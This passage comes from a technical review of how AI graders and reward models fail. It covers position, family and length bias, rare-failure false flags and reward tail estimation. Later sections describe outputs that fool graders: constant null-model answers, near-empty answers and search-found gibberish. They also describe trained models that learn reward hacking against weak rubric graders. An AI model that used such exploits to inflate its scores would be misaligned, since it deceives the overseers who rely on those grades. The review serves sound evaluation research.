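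GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement GPT-5 captured rose from 21% to 61%. These figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful one. Pairwise grading helped less consistently in stricter best-of-4 tests.

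A grader's weak ability to distinguish between responses to the same prompt is less of a problem when a benchmark compares two models' average scores, because averaging reduces the effect of ties and random errors, though not of systematic errors.

### Order, model family and surface features

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether swapping the order of two answers changes which one wins. The graders came from four open-weight model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For 194 prompts, each grader compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The answer shown first won 78% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs overall and in 79% for Gemma. A grader choosing at random would change its verdict in half of the pairs, so position must have decided many of these verdicts.

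The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also discards any information the grades held about the quality of the answers in those pairs.

The same data show that favouritism towards a grader's own family is hard to separate from answer quality. Qwen's support for its own family's answers was 16 percentage points higher than its support for other families' answers, while Yi's was no higher, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. To control for quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how different graders treated the same family's answers.

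| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other three | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

To check whether the family effect reflected a real difference in quality, Awuni and colleagues had language researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Accounting for these labels barely changed the effect. But the two researchers whose labels were kept agreed on only 266 of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

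Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, graders assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' text. Adding token probability to the regression shrank the family coefficient by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

The average advantage of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps between models on a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models by win rate, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.1 points. The advantage should mostly cancel in a comparison of two versions of one model, since both belong to the same family.

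These graders date from 2024, and newer ones are not all biased in the same direction. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave graders identical texts with file names that labelled them as the work of different authors. On human-written texts, Anthropic's graders scored a text up to 0.279 points higher when its label named a rival company's model, while Google's scored it 0.175 points lower. On 90 further texts, graders generally scored their own family's writing higher under a neutral label, but Claude Sonnet scored its own family's lower. Texts labelled with human names also scored higher than texts labelled with model names. Applying the same correction for favouritism to every grader would therefore make some of them less accurate.

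Length has a similar effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared graders' and people's ratings of how verbose models were. The graders' ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. People apparently distinguish long answers from wordy ones more than graders do.

Some tests of graders need no human labels because they change only surface cues and leave the answer the same. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran such a test on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. For example, they put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, or added a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Across seven graders, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, negative cues caused large drops in the score, and positive cues had a smaller effect.

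Xu and colleagues also examined the internal activations of three open-weight graders. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift while the grader scored an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the grader scored an altered answer restored the original score. A simple classifier based on the activations predicted which scores would drop on three benchmarks that they had not used to find these directions. Its AUC was 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.63 for a classifier that used only the text.

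A grader's scores also depend on the scoring prompt. Li and colleagues varied the prompt but kept the answers the same. When they reordered the rubric's levels, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, as did between 28% and 46% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's. Adding a reference answer with full marks changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, but some of those changes may have been corrections. Scores from different scoring prompts are therefore not comparable, even when the grader and the rubric's content are the same.

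### Separating the effects with a regression

An answer's length, the model family it comes from and the grader's severity can all affect its grade. A longer answer from the grader's own family might score well because of its length, its family or its quality. *Skewed Score* (2025), by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a regression to separate such effects. All of its worked examples use simulated data.

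One case follows a fictional researcher who wants to know whether model A or model B answers open questions better. She marks the answers from 1 to 10, and so do two graders, one from A's family and one from B's. The regression gives each answer a position φ on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-off points that divide this scale into ten scores:

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model) + β(grader, model)

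The term β(grader) is a grader's general leniency or severity, and β(model) is the difference between models that is shared by all graders. Favouritism appears in the last term, which is what a particular grader adds for a particular model.

This works because a grader's overall severity cancels when you subtract one model's score from the other's. Suppose the researcher gives A's answers an average of 7 and B's an average of 6. The grader from A's family gives them 6.5 and 5, and the grader from B's family gives them 5.5 and 5. Both graders are more severe than the researcher, but the gaps between the models are still comparable. A leads by 1 point in the researcher's scores, by 1.5 with the grader from A's family, and by 0.5 with the grader from B's family, so each grader has shifted the gap by half a point towards its own family.

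In the simulated data, model A was better, both graders graded more harshly than the researcher, and each seemed to favour models from its own family. The regression also gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The ranges for favouritism partly overlapped, so Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would require more data.

For pairwise verdicts, they add the difference in length between the two answers, with a separate slope for each marker. People may also prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, so the grader's excess preference for length is its slope minus the human slope. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the same approach works for pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

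In another case, the markers' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below zero. The regression showed that the human markers consistently gave higher scores than the model graders, but that there was little disagreement about particular questions. Alpha was far higher after each marker's general severity was removed. The original figure would have made the graders look useless, although a constant difference in severity has little effect on the comparison of two models.

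The regression can separate only the features that someone has measured. It also needs human labels, because a bias that every grader shares would otherwise look like a difference between models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* gives an example of such a bias. Graders' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same outputs did not, and length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the match.

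### Questions that the grader cannot answer

Graders also do worse on hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed poorly with experts on questions it could not answer itself, and this was typical of the five graders they tested. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models, with three labels for each answer. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

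Choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer is easier than grading a single answer, but GPT-4o still did worse on questions it could not answer itself. Without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. When it first wrote its own reference, kappa rose to 0.86 on the questions it could answer but fell to 0.16 on the others, because its references for those were wrong. A human-written reference raised the figures to 0.92 and 0.83.

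A correct reference helps a grader even if a model wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over all five graders, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once experts had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Wrong references are a practical problem, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were incorrect or inconsistent.

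A grader with a correct reference can mark work it could not produce. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave graders solutions or guidelines for each problem. The graders came close to human experts on Olympiad-level maths, and weaker models could mark stronger ones. Without that help, a grader is least reliable on the hardest questions, which also best separate leading models. It may deny a new model credit for a correct answer, or give credit for a convincing wrong one.

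### How a grader applies a rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, tested whether splitting up a long rubric or having a model reword it brings a model's scores closer to those of experts. It used expert scores for 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 logs of AI agents trying to obtain a DNA sequence. The simplest method put the original rubric in one prompt. The others asked about each part separately, had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, or used software to optimise the prompt on synthetic answers. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale.

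| Task | Original rubric | Rubric in parts | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Agent logs | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

"Rubric in parts" covers two methods. For the essays and harmful requests, a model divided the rubric into weighted criteria, and for the other tasks the grader checked a list of required items one by one. The list reduced error for some smaller graders on the biology answers, for example from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini.

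Some of the large errors look like a failure of the prompts rather than ordinary misjudgment by the graders. With the optimised prompt, four of the five graders had the same error, 0.188, on the agent logs. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 on the harmful requests. Different models are unlikely to arrive at the same error through different mistakes, so these prompts probably pushed every grader towards similar scores. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the synthetic answers too closely.

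With the original rubric, GPT-4.1's essay scores were about three points closer to the experts' scores, on a 100-point scale, than those of a small group of non-experts. On the biology answers, its advantage was not statistically significant. Like an agreement rate, an average distance does not show whether the errors favour one model.

A grader can also depart from its own rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four graders compare answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto. Each grader scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used a regression to predict the verdict from the five scores and measured the share of the variance that it left unexplained. If o is the verdict and fⱼ the score on criterion j, the simplest version is

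o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + ε

with ε as the unexplained part. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores and used whichever fitted better. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without.

This tests consistency rather than accuracy, because it involves no human labels. The instructions also told the graders to decide how much each criterion should count in each domain. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore come from sensible changes in the weights, which a regression with fixed weights can't represent. But an unexplained share of 90% is hard to account for this way. The criteria were also not very distinct, because in most settings the rankings on most of them were very highly correlated, often above 0.93.

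When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They argue that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts. Averaging rightly removes random noise, but a systematic preference can produce an equally stable ranking.

### Rare failures in a deployed system

When the failures that a grader looks for are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 model graders to find faults such as mishandled student safety or false claims. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) ran these graders on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct.

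The 21 graders made about 52,000 checks, and fewer than 8% of these produced a false flag, so their agreement with the reviewers would have looked high. But a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed far more often, because confirmed failures made up less than 0.1% of the checks.

The team had most graders mark each case up to five times and flag it only if every run failed it. It also chose a suitable model for each grader and rewrote many rubrics so that only clear and serious faults counted as failures. After these changes, the graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The earlier and later results are not exactly comparable, because reviewers checked all the later flags by hand but used fixed rules for many of the earlier ones. The team also tuned the graders on the same cases it used to measure the result.

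When the two graders disagreed about whether a tutor was sycophantic, people almost always agreed with the one that flagged it, so requiring every run to fail would have been the wrong choice for this behavior. Whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends on the task and the rubric, and finding out which requires human labels.

The grader can also change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. An investigation found that the measurement had changed and the product had not. A benchmark that always uses the latest version of a grader could likewise show a gain or loss when the model being tested has not changed.

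Fewer flags could also mean more missed failures. Obvious, severe failures are too rare in real use to measure directly, so Rohlfs and colleagues checked for this by writing 570 cases that contained them, 12 to 79 per grader, and people reviewed every case. After the changes, the graders flagged all of them, whereas the weakest grader had flagged 73% before. However, a perfect result on 12 cases is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

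Audits that sample ordinary outputs have the same difficulty with a grader's own extreme errors. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets full marks. A sample of 100 would include such an output about 1% of the time. A sample of 16,422, the larger of the two behind GPT-5-Nano's figures, would include at least one about 81% of the time, but mixed in with more than 1,300 ordinary disagreements. It would not visibly change the agreement rate, so someone would have to read the disagreements one by one to find it. Written test cases like MagicSchool's can cover rare failures, but only those that somebody has anticipated.

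## Searches for extreme grading errors

Audits of ordinary outputs seldom find a grader's rarest errors, so researchers have also looked for them in two other ways. Some measure how quickly the highest grades become rarer in a large sample. Their results mostly suggest that reward models have light tails, in which case a KL penalty might work. Others search directly for worthless text that scores well, and have found some that outscores good answers.

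### How to read a tail from a sample

A Q-Q plot plots a sample's sorted values against a reference distribution's values at the same ranks. If the two shapes match, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential distribution is the natural reference here because it marks the boundary between light and heavy tails. The table gives the values that the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of draws exceed.

| Distribution | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
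|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Exponential, Pr(X > x) = exp(−x) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Pareto, Pr(X > x) = 1/x² | 10 | 32 | 100 |

The exponential values rise in equal steps. The normal values rise in shrinking steps, so their plot against the exponential bends downwards. The Pareto values rise in growing steps, so their plot gets steeper without limit.

The Hill estimator puts a number on a power-law tail. Sort the sample from the largest value x₁ downwards, choose how many values k to count as the tail, and calculate

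H = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ/xₖ₊₁)

with i running from 1 to k. If the tail falls like 1/xᵃ, H is close to 1/a, so the Pareto distribution in the table gives 0.5. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing k: a small k keeps to the far tail, where the power law fits best, but makes the estimate noisy. Analysts therefore plot H for many values of k and look for a stretch where it holds steady. A light-tailed sample has no such stretch.

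H also depends on where the scale's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 100 to every grade doesn't change the shape of the tail, but with a cut-off at 10 it would lower the estimate for the Pareto tail from 0.5 to about 0.08.

### Tests of two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues applied these methods to an OpenAssistant reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and to the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model graded 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also graded 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer than random sequences to what a model in training would produce.

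The Pythia model's grades for random text were close to a normal distribution, and so were Starling's grades for Llama's texts. For Llama's texts, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's grades for random text were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier stood apart on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A steady estimate of 0.20 would mean a tail that falls like 1/x⁵.

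Sampling is a slow way to find extreme grades, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would grade highly. The highest-graded sequence they found got 2.24, compared with a base grade of −0.33 for Llama. The natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would write it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, but its average grade would be only 0.026 higher than Llama's. Keeping the best of roughly 630,000 Llama answers takes a similar divergence and would raise the grade far more.

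In a heavy-tailed distribution, the negative log-probability per point of grade falls towards zero as grades rise. In the Pareto distribution, a value above 1,000 has a negative log-probability of 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per point. The sequence that the search found had about 520 nats per point, which is far from what a heavy tail would give.

Kwa and colleagues then tested the effect of a heavy-tailed error by adding one artificially. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, treating a reward model's grade as true quality and adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The combined grade still passed one billion, and the outputs filled up with "the". The experiment confirms that heavy-tailed error is dangerous, but it is not evidence that real reward models have such error.

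### Whether the highest grades are deserved

These tests measured the grade U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed grade strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in quality and error would otherwise have to cancel. But they do cancel when a disastrous answer, such as the medical answer with a hundredfold dose, gets an ordinary grade. Its very low quality offsets its large error, so the error doesn't show up in the distribution of grades.

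A light tail also doesn't show that the highest-graded answers are correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used reward models to grade 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher grades on average, but the grades of wrong answers often varied more, so most of the answers with the very highest grades could be wrong.

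Wrong answers can be more likely than correct ones to get extremely high grades even without a heavy tail. Suppose grades are normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. About 16% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones get a grade above 2, so a grade above 2 is evidence of a correct answer. But a wrong answer is about 14 times as likely as a correct one to get a grade above 5.

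Gui and colleagues directly compared grades with correctness for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. They then asked which measurements predict where limiting n would improve best-of-n. The average correctness of the top-graded answers had an AUC of 0.98, and the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly had an AUC of 0.97. The spread of the highest grades, which needs no correctness labels, had an AUC of 0.36, no better than guessing. Only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so these figures are imprecise, but the difference between 0.98 and 0.36 is too large to be chance.

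A 7B Starling model was one of the reward models that failed. On programming tasks, the answer it graded highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than an answer picked at random. Kwa and colleagues had measured a light tail in Starling's grades for Llama's texts, but that result did not predict this failure.

The input format matters too. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 8B reward model grade 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the input included both the question and the answer, the accuracy of the top-graded answer did not decline significantly as the number of candidates grew. When the input was only the answer, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6.0 points lower at the best of 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause a significant decline, so the drop was probably due partly to the changed format and not only to the missing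 question.

### Small samples, ceilings and prompted graders

Later measurements on newer reward models also point to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the grades that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, gave to a small Llama model's work on competition maths. In nine sets of outputs added to check two initial examples, the distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but the top 20% of grades fitted a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

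A tail measurement covers only the range that its sample reaches. A sample of 16,000 outputs has about a 5% chance of missing an extreme error that affects one output in 5,300, and training could move a model entirely to such outputs at a divergence of 8.6 nats from the original model. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues with heavy-tailed errors, the true quality of the best-of-n answer usually peaked at 100 to 1,000 samples, but in one case it peaked only near 65,536, the largest n they tried.

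Tail estimates can also suggest a difference that isn't there. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text by four language models. The measure, like H, is positive for a power-law tail; it is zero for an exponential or normal one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise inside one model appeared to raise the measure from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, it was 0.91 without the noise and 0.92 with it. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 values beyond the cut-off, or about 31,000 outputs if the cut-off marks the top 5%.

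The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1 and seemed to have very heavy tails, with estimates from 0.91 to 1.21. Zhou attributes this to scores piling up near the ceiling. After converting each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling, Zhou found estimates between −0.18 and 0 for the top 1% and concluded that the true tails were light. That conclusion is too strong, because the shape of the tail depends on the scale. For small probabilities the conversion is almost a logarithm, which turns any power-law tail into an exponential one. The relevant scale for a benchmark is the one on which it averages scores. Zhou notes that the ceiling problem does not affect the results of Kwa and colleagues, whose reward models had no maximum grade.

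Most graders that work from a prompt have a maximum grade. *Best-of-Tails* adapts the Hill estimator to grades between 0 and 1 by replacing a grade r with 1/(1 − r), so that 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The result measures how densely grades cluster just below the maximum, not whether they are correct. The formula divides by zero when a grader gives full marks.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the error tail of a prompted grader. For such graders, the equivalent of an extreme error is giving full marks to a worthless output.

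### A constant answer that beat real models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, found outputs that caused extreme grading errors on three popular benchmarks. They submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same irrelevant text for every question. They prepared the text without using the benchmarks' questions. GPT-4-1106-Preview was the grader for all three benchmarks.

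| Benchmark | Best verified model, before October 2024 | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| MT-Bench, first turn, out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

A careful human would give a constant text like this a win rate of zero, so the average grading error on AlpacaEval 2.0 was about 77 points out of a possible 100 before any adjustment. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers, increased the error by almost ten points because the text was short.

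Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. Testing the grader with those alone would have made it look robust. The successful texts exploited a weakness in how the grader processed its input, which ordinary answers would hardly ever trigger.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the null-model test on current graders. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested other manipulated answers on graders from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before giving its verdict, the manipulation worked much less often, but still sometimes worked.

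### Near-empty answers that graders accept

Worthless outputs that fool a grader can be very simple. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave graders ten answers with no content, such as a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The graders had the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched. The table shows how often they accepted these answers on five sets of reasoning questions, alongside their accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers with human-checked labels.

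| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

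GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B graded ordinary answers almost equally accurately, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Claude 4 Sonnet's highest false acceptance rate was for a single blank space given as the answer to high-school maths problems. Blank answers can also reach a benchmark by accident, for example when a model's run fails. Marking these failures correct more than half the time would distort a comparison between models.

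Removing the question from the grader's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school maths. The grader may have been solving the problem itself and comparing that solution, rather than the empty response, with the correct answer. On broader reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the grader reason first and vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

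Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. None of the ten test answers was in the added data. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, since an earlier grader trained only on those had an average rate of 1.1%. Adding the opening sentences lowered the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. These results show that the grader resists one kind of empty answer, but it might still mark another kind as correct.

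### Why sampling and searching disagree

Current reward models also make extreme errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model whose top grades had looked normal on competition maths. Their search used only the grades it returned.

| Text | Average grade | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
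| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Gibberish from one version of the search | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from another version | +43.78 | 100% |

If the gibberish deserves no higher a grade than random tokens, its grading error is 37 to 47 points, about twice the gap between the grades for random text and GPT-5's answers. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B also graded gibberish above GPT-5's answers, with averages of +16.86 and +14.81 for gibberish and +8.12 for GPT-5. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about +7, and adding the last 256 raised the grade above +30.

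These results are compatible with a light tail. A tail measurement weights each error by how often the sampled model makes it, and neither random typing nor ordinary writing produces this gibberish noticeably often. Kwa and colleagues had already found an unlikely text with a raised grade. The later search found much higher grades, but high grades make a tail heavy only if they are not too improbable.

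Someone can write such an output directly, however improbable it is. A null model returns its text every time without penalty, because a benchmark checks the answers and not how likely a normal model would be to write them. A light-tailed error distribution under a base model therefore doesn't protect against extreme grading errors on submitted answers.

When a model is trained with a KL penalty, an output's improbability under the base model does matter, and it depends heavily on the output's length. With the grade advantage of 0.4 from the earlier example, an output as improbable as the text Kwa and colleagues found, at 1,340 nats, dominates the model's answers only when β is below 0.0003. A one-word answer could be far more likely. If the base model gave it once in 485 million attempts, or 20 nats, it would dominate at any β below 0.02, and a model could use it for 1% of answers at a divergence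 of 0.14 nats. Zhao and colleagues first noticed the weakness because a model they were training had begun to produce almost only such answers.

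## Experiments that train models against a grader

Audits and searches show which errors a grader can make. Researchers find out which of those errors a model will learn to cause by training it against one grader and scoring its answers with a better grader not used in training. If only the training grader's score goes up, the model has learned to exploit that grader's errors.

### The original experiment

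Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the score it received from the large reward model.

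The large grader's score rose and then fell, while the small grader's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the large grader's score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α mostly determines the early rise and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

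Larger training graders had a smaller β, so the decline was slower. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were barely better than chance at every size. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because true quality would then keep rising with the grade. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the grader was trained on.

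Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much the amount of labelled data matters. Their reference grader had 70 billion parameters and their training graders had 0.6 to 4 billion. They also analysed a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is independent and normal with standard deviation σ. In that model, the true gain at divergence D cannot exceed

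σ√(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. Moving more than 6.4 nats from the base model then can't raise the limit. In the experiments, true gains grew roughly with the square root of ln M. At that rate, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

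Many recent experiments replace reward models with prompted graders that apply a rubric, the same kind of grader many benchmarks use. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, trains small models against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B and uses the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation.

### Weak and strong rubric graders

The most detailed of these experiments comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same, including a small KL penalty.

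A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each training grader with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts per field. On the medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of all criteria, wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%. The false-pass rate is higher among the criteria that the answers failed. The panel gave the untrained model a medical score of about 25%. If this means the panel rejected roughly three-quarters of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini passed about one in seven of the rejected criteria.

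To follow the errors during training, they defined an exploitation rate, which they measured every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts per field:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria for all prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader now gives credit for the criterion but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. For example, if the model gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject only the one with weight 5, the exploitation rate is 50%.

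| Training grader | Field | False passes before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against GPT-4o-mini, at least 65% of the credit in each new batch was for criteria that all three panel members thought the answer had failed. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

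The rate is an imperfect measure of what the model learns in training, because the model writes new answers at every checkpoint and some criteria gain credit by chance. As real improvement slows, these chance credits make up more of the total, which could raise the rate even if the model had learned nothing new about the grader. The panel's scores are better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, and in science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the last checkpoint in both fields, so they gave no reason to stop earlier. A signal calculated from the model's token probabilities did peak near the right time to stop.

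HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, showed a similar reversal. The table gives the scores of the two medical models on 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Trained against GPT-4o-mini | Trained against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

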